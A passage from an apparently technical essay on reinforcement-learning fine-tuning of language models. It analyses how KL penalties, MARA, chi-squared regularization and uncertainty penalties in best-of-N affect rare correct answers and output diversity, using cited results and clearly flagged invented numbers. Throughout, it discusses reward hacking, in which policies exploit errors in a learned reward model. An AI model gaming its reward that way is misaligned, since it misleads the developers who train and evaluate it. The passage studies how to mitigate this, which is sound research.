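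A very small β makes the policy extremely sensitive to differences in reward. With β = 0.001 and two answers that are equally common in the reference model, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ is effectively zero.

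This sensitivity helps a rare answer only if the rewards are accurate. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.005 outweighs a hundredfold difference in rarity. A learned reward model's errors are much larger than that, so they would largely determine which answer is more likely. Weakening the KL penalty therefore strengthens the case for another protection, such as an uncertainty penalty.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

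GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the method picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

R(z) + β · ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

The added term exactly offsets an answer's low probability under the reference model, so the best policy gives all good answers the same probability. For example, with reference probabilities of 0.20 and 0.002, β = 0.1 and an initial reward of 1 for both answers, the familiar answer's reward stays at 1 and the novel one's rises to 1.46. Rewards below the threshold don't change.

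In the first test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, most often 1, which was more likely under the starting model. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. According to the formula for the best policy, 1 should keep its original lead, but 2 should not vanish. So some of the collapse probably came from the training process.

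The second test used open-ended chat prompts, and a learned reward model scored the answers. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that compare each answer's score with the scores of other answers sampled for the same prompt. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored the results.

| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
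|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Both versions of MARA did better with the second reward model, which suggests that they exploited the first one less. The evidence on variety is mixed. The count of distinct kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so the usual-KL version's small lead could be due to chance. Neither version improved semantic diversity over RLOO by more than 0.001.

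In the third test, models designed drug-like molecules. MARA found 4 to 12 percent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method for the same number of scored candidates, but it did not increase the number of broadly different structures.

These tests support MARA as a way to preserve several good answers, but they don't include hard questions where the familiar answers are wrong. MARA may be less effective on those questions for two reasons. It can raise the reward only of answers that the policy samples. It also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a method of solution that allows many wordings would still be sampled more often than one that allows few. If the reward model is learned, a rare answer that passes the threshold by mistake also receives the same kind of bonus as a novel correct one.

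### Combining the two penalties

None of these papers works out what happens to a novel answer when a run carries both penalties. The calculation below is original and uses invented numbers. It takes the familiar and novel answers from the earlier ensemble example, where the novel answer's mean reward is 0.6 higher and its variance is 0.60 higher, and gives them reference probabilities of 0.20 and 0.002. Subtracting λ times the variance from each mean gives the odds of the novel answer against the familiar one:

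odds = (0.002 / 0.20) · exp((0.6 − 0.60λ) / β)

At β = 0.1 without an uncertainty penalty, the exponential is e⁶, or about 403, and the odds are about 4 to 1 in favor of the novel answer. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the lead in reward to 0.3, which reduces the exponential to e³, or about 20, and the odds to about 1 to 5. The table shows other combinations.

| β | No uncertainty penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
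|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,600 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 100 |
| 0.2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 22 | 1 to 100 |

At β = 0.1, the novel answer can survive the KL penalty alone. With λ = 0.5, it can survive the uncertainty penalty if the KL penalty is weak enough. It loses when both have these moderate strengths. Its break-even λ is

λ* = (difference in means − β · ln(ratio of reference probabilities)) / (difference in variances)

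which is 0.23 at β = 0.1, compared with 1 when only the penalized scores matter. At β = 0.2 the novel answer loses even with no uncertainty penalty.

A developer could easily miss this interaction by tuning the penalties separately. In the ensemble example, any λ between 0.24 and 1 rejected an overrated wrong answer whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 and kept the novel correct one. If the wrong answer also has a reference probability of 0.002, the KL penalty at β = 0.1 shifts that range to 0.06–0.23, so every λ that worked before now makes the novel answer less likely than the familiar one.

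More comparisons of similar solutions reduce the uncertainty penalty, and fine-tuning the reference model on such solutions reduces the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, cutting the novel answer's standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.4 would bring the odds to about 2 to 1 in its favor. Raising its reference probability from 0.002 to 0.02 instead would also bring the odds to about 2 to 1.

### When staying close preserves variety

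The KL penalty can also protect rare correct answers. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied planning as a search for paths through a network of 100 points. They first trained a small transformer on example paths, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded any valid path between a given pair of points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100 percent accuracy on its training pairs but found fewer and fewer different paths, until it gave only one per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as this variety disappeared.

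With a KL penalty, the model kept finding many paths, but its training accuracy stayed below 100 percent. A stronger penalty gave more variety and lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula much like the one for π*. At each point, the probability of a next step is either zero or proportional to

(starting model's probability) · exp(chance that the step leads to a valid path / β)

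Under the KL penalty, a correct step that the starting model sometimes takes keeps a reasonable probability, but a correct step it almost never takes is hard to make common. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves variety when the starting model is capable but can hold back learning when that model is weak.

Their results fit GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis. Keeping the reference odds helps preserve a correct answer that the reference model gives reasonably often, which ordinary training might otherwise drop. But it also keeps a very rare correct answer much less likely than the common ones. The planning experiments used a one-layer transformer and a simple task, so the size of this trade-off may be quite different in a large language model.

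Real training can also miss the target when β is small. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer but may be unable to reproduce the reference model's exact proportions over all correct answers. As β shrinks, the objective increasingly favors whichever reachable policy is right most often, and that policy may produce very few of the correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to reward maximization itself, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove.

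Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, in which nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy can look back only one symbol, so it can't represent π* exactly. At β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on three correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on one. Another policy with the same limit could have come almost twice as close to the filtered reference model, although it would have given more wrong answers. Gradient training also collapsed at small β when the policy could represent the target. This is a toy example, but it suggests that a low β may not preserve the odds given by the formula.

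One possible response is to apply the penalty only among correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a penalty, CoKL, which compares how the reference model and the policy divide their probability among correct answers, regardless of how often each model is right. The policy can abandon wrong answers without penalty but is penalized for dropping correct ones. CoKL is still lowest when the policy matches the reference model's proportions, so it protects a rare correct answer but doesn't favor raising its share of the probability above the reference level.

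### Training on checkable answers

When a program checks answers, developers often remove the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It also checks final answers with a rule, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty.

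A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50 percent on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent when trained with ordinary GRPO. DAPO removes the KL penalty, but the breakdown of the gain covers only several other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the removal contributed.

One of those other changes loosens a different constraint on rare answers, the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. GRPO normally clips each update so that it doesn't reward increases beyond 20 percent. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. DAPO raises the limit to 28 percent, which kept the model's outputs more varied and increased its AIME score from 36 to 38 percent.

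NVIDIA researchers working on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) argue for keeping a small KL penalty. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math, code, science, puzzles and instruction following with β = 0.0001, and found that even this weak penalty slowed the loss of variety compared with no penalty. They suggest that removing the penalty makes more sense for a raw pretrained model than for one like theirs, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's outputs.

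As training went on, the KL term began to dominate the loss and progress slowed. The researchers responded by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. They did this several times, usually when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. One of these resets restored progress after a sharp drop in coding performance. But the researchers often changed the data, the reward or the number of samples at the same time, so the final gains can't all be credited to the resets.

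The formula for π* implies that each round of training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(difference in rewards / β), if training reaches its target each time. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example at β = 0.15, the better but rarer answer is still behind after the first round, with odds of 0.8 to 1. After a reset and a second round, it leads by about 4 to 1. Resets don't change the odds between equally rewarded answers. They would also favor a wrong answer that is rewarded too highly, so they are riskier with a learned reward model than with a reliable checker.

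In theory, k such rounds lead to the same policy as one round with β/k, but the results can differ in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a learned reward model to compare resets with a schedule that lowered β to match. The schedule did better than a fixed β, and resets did better still. The paper's proposed explanation is that each new reference model keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well.

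Some reported effects of the KL penalty may also come from how software computes it. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four common ways of doing this. When every sample comes from the current policy, only subtracting the log-ratio of the policy's and reference model's probabilities from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Placing the same log-ratio directly in the loss has an average effect of zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference model. A developer who changes β while using that second method could wrongly conclude that the KL penalty doesn't affect novel answers.

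With the two methods that trained stably, smaller values of β gave higher math scores. KL penalties were more useful when the policy learned from answers generated by older copies of itself, as often happens in large training runs. In that setting, the same two methods stabilized otherwise unstable training.

### Does training go beyond the base model?

If training only redistributed probability among answers the starting model already gives, it could make rare correct answers more common but never produce new ones. Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers is limited in this way. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

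*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known source for the view that reinforcement learning only brings out answers the base model (the model before this training) could already produce. It found that trained models do better with one attempt, but base models catch up when both get many. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that more questions across their benchmarks lost a verified correct answer after training than gained one.

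*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the claim on 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only after training. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. But its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 percent, so solving them didn't require finding a very rare answer. The study also found that longer training added a modest but real gain in reasoning.

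On the other side, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can also extend a model's abilities. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), presents both positions and warns that the answer depends on the base model, the training method and whether test problems have leaked into the training data.

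In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Sharpening the base model, which makes its likely answers even more likely, produced no such gain. They then had the base model write each solution, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain.

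The combined system also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 percent of problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. It takes more compute because it runs both models at every step, but it shows that most of the accuracy gain is possible while losing less coverage.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as absent from a base model. The model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether an answer seems new depends on how many times someone samples. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing in 256 attempts, and most tests would count it as beyond the base model. It has only a 0.16 percent chance of appearing among the 16 answers that DAPO samples for a prompt. The formula for π* implies that this answer could become the most likely one at β = 0.1 if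 it alone were correct, but training can't reward it until the policy produces it. For answers this rare, removing the KL penalty does little good unless something also makes the policy more likely to sample them.

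## Testing caution on sampled answers before training

A developer can use best-of-N to try an uncertainty penalty before training with it. The developer samples a pool of answers to each prompt from the reference model and records each answer's score, its uncertainty and whether it is correct. Testing another penalty strength then takes little compute, because the developer only has to recompute the penalized scores and find the highest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and drew random subsets from them, so they could use one set of samples for every setting they tried.

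A developer can also use the same pool to imitate training under a KL penalty, by drawing an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(penalized score / β) instead of taking the top one. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, call this soft best-of-N and note that it has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Answers the reference model favors appear in the pool more often, so the draw already reflects its preferences. This lets the developer test λ and β together, which matters because a novel answer can survive either penalty alone but not both. However, a small β requires a large pool. Huang and colleagues note that imitating the KL-penalized policy by rejection sampling can take e^(R/β) samples, where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 samples.

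A best-of-N trial stays closer to the reference model than training does. It can't return any answer more than N times as often as the reference model does, so its KL divergence from that model is at most ln N, or 6.2 for N = 512. The summarization policies that Xu and colleagues trained reached divergences between 9 and 193. Coste and colleagues found that penalties which stopped reward hacking under best-of-N did not stop it in reinforcement learning until they added a KL penalty. A good result in the trial is therefore weak evidence that a penalty will prevent reward hacking in training. A bad result for novel answers is more informative, because if the penalized scores already rank a correct novel answer below a wrong familiar one, training on those scores will push the policy toward the wrong answer.

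### Why more samples can make best-of-N worse

Suppose a reward model scores one wrong answer far too highly, above every other answer, and the reference model gives that answer once in 10,000 tries. The mistake almost never matters with a single sample, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples has a 63 percent chance of selecting that wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the policy that best-of-N is trying to match, which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over that policy's own answers. If N is large enough compared with C, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times

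C · ln(1/ε) / N + ε · √N

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger N gives more weight to rare answers, where large errors can go unnoticed.

The best N therefore depends on the prompt and is (C/ε)^(2/3), leaving out constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.05, this is about 22 for a prompt whose correct answer has a reference probability of 0.2, and about 460 when that probability is 0.002. Even with the best N, the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error reduces that loss by 37 percent. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N cannot beat this rate in general.

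### Chi-squared regularization

Their alternative separates the number of samples from the amount of caution. It aims for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − γ · χ²(π, π_ref), where χ² = ½ · E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²]

The strength γ corresponds to β in a KL penalty. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero shows that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) equals (r(y) − τ)/γ, or zero if the score is below τ. The threshold τ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Above τ, the ratio therefore grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

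The method has four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score each one.
2. Find the threshold τ for which the average of max(0, r − τ) over the pool equals γ.
3. Go through answers in turn, accepting each with probability (r − τ)/(R − τ), where R is the highest possible score. Never accept an answer that scores below τ.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more ordinary sample. (In the experiments, Huang and colleagues fell back on best-of-N instead.)

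For example, suppose that eight of ten answers score 0.5, one scores 0.7 and one scores 1.0. With γ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.47. The target gives the top answer a probability of 53 percent and the next one 23 percent, and the other eight share the remaining 24 percent. Best-of-N would always return the top answer, and this method's target would also give that answer all the probability at γ = 0.01.

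More samples don't make the method greedier. They only give a better estimate of τ, which depends on how many answers score well and hardly at all on the single highest score. Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed γ and large enough N, the loss stays below a constant times

ε · √C + γ · C + ε²/γ

however large N becomes.

Chi-squared regularization keeps overrated wrong answers rare by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The same limit keeps novel correct answers rare. When the only correct answer has a reference probability of 0.002 and the scores are perfect, the best policy gives it 2 percent of the time under chi-squared regularization with γ = 0.1, compared with 98 percent under a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

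The gap arises because the two penalties differ greatly for rare answers. A policy that always gives the same answer, one with reference probability p, incurs a penalty of γ · (1/p − 1)/2. At γ = 0.1, that is 0.2 for an answer that the reference model gives one time in five, 25 for one time in 500, and 500 for one time in 10,000. The corresponding KL penalties at β = 0.1 all stay below 1.

Equal values of γ and β don't produce equal caution, so a fairer test uses the γ recommended in the theory, ε/√C. Taken at face value with ε = 0.05, that formula gives a γ of about 0.0022 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.002, and the policy would then give that answer 89 percent of the time. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, the recommended γ is ten times as large. If a developer tuned γ on such easy prompts and used it everywhere, the policy would give the rare answer only 9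 percent of the time. The developer usually doesn't know C for a new prompt, because that requires knowing how often the reference model gets it right.

### What every selection rule can lose

Some of the loss on rare answers has nothing to do with caution, because Huang and colleagues' worst-case bound applies to every selection rule. For any C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a case in which the rule falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient C or less by at least

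¼ · √(C · ε²)

For a policy that always gives the same answer, whose reference probability is p, C is 1/p. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 when p = 1/16 and 0.125 when p = 0.01.

In the proof, the reward model gives every answer the same score, so the scores contain no information. If the selection rule moves far from the reference model, the true reward might favor the reference model's usual answers. If the rule stays close, the true reward might favor the rare answers that the rule did not select. In both cases, the reward model's average error is at most ε.

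An optimistic rule loses when the usual answers are better, and a pessimistic rule loses when the rare ones are. The bound comes from missing information, so changing λ can't remove it, but better scores or better coverage can lower it. Halving ε halves the bound, and so does making the answer four times as common under the reference model.

Best-of-N without a penalty will also miss some rare correct answers. A developer should therefore compare a trial's results at each penalty with those at λ = 0 on the same pool, and attribute only the additional misses to the penalty.

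### Caution with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, harder competition math (MATH), and college math and chemistry questions. They used several small language models and four reward models with 1.4 to about 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with up to 8,192 samples per problem. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample. The chi-squared results use the best γ.

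| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM (about 8B) | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Caution turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, but reduced the improvement by about a sixth with the strongest. The standard errors are about 2 points, so both differences are probably real. A smaller γ would have brought the method closer to best-of-N, so part of the reduction with ArmoRM may come from the range of γ values the researchers tried. Many of the differences for other models and tasks were too small to distinguish from chance.

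Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail and found that ArmoRM scored every wrong answer below the best correct one, so best-of-N will pick a correct answer to that problem if N is large enough. They acknowledge that their method may be too conservative when a reward model already underestimates the true reward, which can easily happen with a novel correct answer.

### Ranking answers by familiarity

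Yu and colleagues criticize the chi-squared method as "overly conservative in practice", although one of them, Adam Block, helped design it. They object that the method restricts the whole distribution of selected answers, so it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They instead subtract their feature-prediction penalty from each answer's score.

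The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. They trained the predictor only on the language model's answers to GSM8K training problems. They then ranked the sampled answers by reward alone, by reward minus the penalty, and by the penalty alone, which selects the most familiar-looking answer. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many outside mathematics. The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

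| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three, and on GSM8K the combination also beat 79.3 percent, the reward model's best accuracy at any N. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak, so some reward hacking probably remained.

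Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty on GSM8K. They put scores and uncertainties on a common scale and took a weighted average of the two. Their weights are equivalent to the following values of λ. Accuracy is again at N = 512.

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% |
| 0.25 | 72.5% |
| 0.67 | 76.0% |
| 1.5 | 80.2% |
| 4 | 81.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 79.8% |

A developer relying on this table would choose a strong penalty. Once λ reaches 1.5, the reward model's score has little effect on accuracy, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from returning typical answers.

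Typical answers do well on GSM8K partly because the language model usually gets these problems right and partly because of formatting. The prompt required the final number to follow a particular marker, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that ignored this instruction. Adding the penalty moved one correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. Yu and colleagues say that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that ranking by familiarity filters out the ones that don't. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A developer can separate the two with a checker that accepts a correct answer in any format.

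The BIG-Bench Hard result reflects the reward model's errors more than the benefit of familiarity. An accuracy of 1.7 percent means that the reward model consistently scored wrong answers above correct ones, so almost any other ranking would have done better. At N = 1 every ranking returns the same random sample, and the reward model's best accuracy at any N was 17.3 percent, so a random sample was right at most about 17 percent of the time. Familiarity raised accuracy only to 22 percent, and the results don't show how often the 512 samples included a correct answer.

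Yu and colleagues also proved that their penalty beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified model, but the model leaves out answers that are correct because of something novel, such as a proof that depends on an unfamiliar step. It treats an answer as a list of familiar and unfamiliar features and assumes that the true reward depends only on the familiar ones. Unfamiliar features can therefore mislead the reward model but never make an answer better. Under that assumption, the best answer in the pool is, on average, no more unusual than the rest, so the penalty does a fixed amount of harm while its benefit grows with N.

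The two methods also treat a novel correct answer differently. Chi-squared regularization gives the same boost to all answers with the same score, so a rare answer keeps the odds it had under the reference model against an equally scored common one. Yu and colleagues' penalty moves the rare answer below the common one. Their criticism of the chi-squared method may be fair for average accuracy on GSM8K, where they compared the two, but that doesn't show that their penalty is better for novel answers.

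### Why average accuracy is not enough

A rule that favors common answers can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, on 198 hard science problems with two small models. Average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the other, but voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the problems for the first model and 65.7 percent for the second. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a single sample is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. Average accuracy can still rise if large gains on a few other problems outweigh many losses of this kind.

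An uncertainty penalty based on familiarity tends to favor common answers, as majority voting does. Its effect on rare correct answers should therefore show up on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report results for those problems separately.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this split to study other selection methods, separating problems where the majority is right from those where the majority is wrong but some answer is right. Majority voting scores zero on the second kind by definition. On GSM8K, the paper's method, which examines the reasoning behind competing answers, got 65 percent of the second kind right and 97 percent of the first. A method can therefore recover rare correct answers without losing much accuracy on the rest.

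### Splitting the test

The missing test for an uncertainty penalty needs no new samples. The developer can run it on the pool as follows:

1. Use half of each problem's answers to find the most common final answer, and note whether it is right.
2. On the other half, pick the answer with the highest penalized score at each value of λ.
3. Report accuracy separately for problems where the most common answer is right and problems where it is wrong.

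Using separate halves keeps a lucky set of samples from affecting both the grouping and the result. The following numbers are invented and describe 1,000 problems.

| λ | All problems | Most common answer right (700) | Most common answer wrong (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 88% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 70.9% | 91% | 24% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 95% | 17% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 97% | 9% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 98% | 4% |

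The penalty barely changes average accuracy, which is slightly highest at λ = 1. However, the last column shows that λ = 1 loses 33 of the 84 problems on which best-of-N had found a correct answer that wasn't the most common one. λ = 4 loses 72 of them, even though its average accuracy is almost the same as with no penalty. A developer might accept λ = 1 for a tutor that covers routine exercises, but someone who wants new solutions to hard problems would do better with no penalty here, or with a different uncertainty signal.

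The values in the last column won't necessarily fall. When the most common answer is wrong, the answer that wins without a penalty may be a strange one that exploits the reward model. If the penalty mostly removes such answers, correct ones would win more often and accuracy would rise in both groups. The same table can be used to compare different uncertainty signals. One is the lower confidence bound that *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives from the statistical error in a reward model's parameters and applies to best-of-N.

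Even within a group, a small net change can result from larger changes that partly cancel out. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) separately counts rescues, where a changed answer goes from wrong to right, and regressions, where it goes from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of problems. A net loss of 33 could come from 33 regressions and no rescues, or from 60 regressions and 27 rescues. In the second case, the penalty removes many wrong answers along with the right ones, and a more accurate signal might keep the rescues without the regressions.

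Ma and Zhang's figures also show how many problems the test needs. They drew 16 answers from each of three models on 150 competition problems. The majority answer was right 78.4 percent of the time, and the pool contained a correct answer 87.7 percent of the time. When the majority was wrong, the pool contained a correct answer only 43 percent of the time, so no method that selects from the pool could have fixed most of the failures. For a single model, that leaves about 14 of the 150 problems on which a penalty could lose a correct minority answer. In the invented example, 43 percent of the 300 problems is 129. The 17 percent accuracy at λ = 1 has a margin of error of about 4 points, and resampling whole problems would give a margin for the change from λ = 0.

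The size of the pool limits how rare an answer the test can cover. An answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries has a 5 percent chance of appearing among 512 samples and an 86 percent chance among 20,000. If an answer is too rare to appear in the pool, the developer can add a known correct solution and raise λ until that solution no longer scores highest. This shows how large a penalty would reject the solution, but not how often the model would produce it.

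Final answers also don't show whether a method is novel, since both solutions to the cube problem end in 1,260. To measure the loss of novel methods, the developer can group the correct answers by their main idea and track how often the top-scoring answer comes from each group as λ rises.

If the best penalty differs between the two groups of problems, a single λ has to be a compromise. Hsu and colleagues choose how cautious to be on each prompt from the distribution of its scores. In their model, with scores between 0 and 1, the share of answers within a distance u of the top score is u^(1/κ). They estimate κ from the pool. With κ = 0.5, only 1 percent of answers score within 0.1 of the top, and their method acts more like soft best-of-N, because a cautious rule would rarely pick one of them. With κ = 2, 32 percent score that close, and the method acts more like chi-squared regularization.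 They report better results than fixed strategies across a range of models and tasks.

This could help a novel correct answer that stands out from a pool of low scores. It would also help a wrong answer that stands out because the reward model overrates it, since the two can't be told apart by their scores alone.

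## Finding out what made a model bland

If a model trained with an uncertainty penalty turns out bland, its developer can't assume the penalty caused it, because models trained without one also lose variety. The cause may be the example answers the model learned from, the taste of the raters or judge, reward maximization itself, or the KL penalty. Removing the uncertainty penalty would fix none of these and could bring reward hacking back.

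### The stage where variety disappears

The easiest check is to measure how varied the model's answers are at each saved checkpoint. An uncertainty penalty applies only when an evaluator scores answers, so it can't have caused a loss of variety that happened before that scoring began.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. Its Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the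 change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The recipe as described has no uncertainty penalty, and its reinforcement learning has no KL penalty either. A third group of models, trained without the first two stages, kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity but solved only 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems. The final Think model solved 93 percent.

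Researchers have often blamed the loss of variety more on preference training than on fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes two such studies. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than models with only supervised fine-tuning, and a later study by Liu also placed the loss at the preference stage. A comparison that starts from the fine-tuned model doesn't count any variety already lost during fine-tuning.

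Measured from the base model, diversity often falls more during fine-tuning than during DPO. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, another open model family. The score fell from 45.4 percent to 20.8 percent after fine-tuning, then to 10.8 percent after DPO. Fine-tuning lowered the score by more points, but DPO still removed about half of what remained. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a drop at every stage of an earlier Olmo family.

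The fine-tuning data seem to matter a lot. Two teacher models wrote the reasoning examples for Think, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40 percent of the diversity Think had lost. The starting points also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. There is more direct evidence from fiction, where many models overuse the name Elias and stories about lighthouses. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

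A model's answers can become less diverse simply because fewer of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained. On math, 57 to 64 percent remained, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 percent did. A developer who looked only at total diversity on HumanEval would have thought the model had become bland, when it was mostly writing fewer wrong programs.

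### Raters and judges who prefer familiar text

A reward model can underrate a novel correct answer without being uncertain about it, if the raters themselves prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a term added to the true reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

A positive α means that raters favor answers to which the base model assigns high probability, beyond what the answers' quality justifies. The estimate of α comes from comparing overall helpfulness ratings with average log-probability per token in 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer answers, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. It was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

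Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Familiar wording may be easier to follow, so part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

With this bias, the best policy under a KL penalty no longer keeps the reference model's odds between equally good answers. It becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

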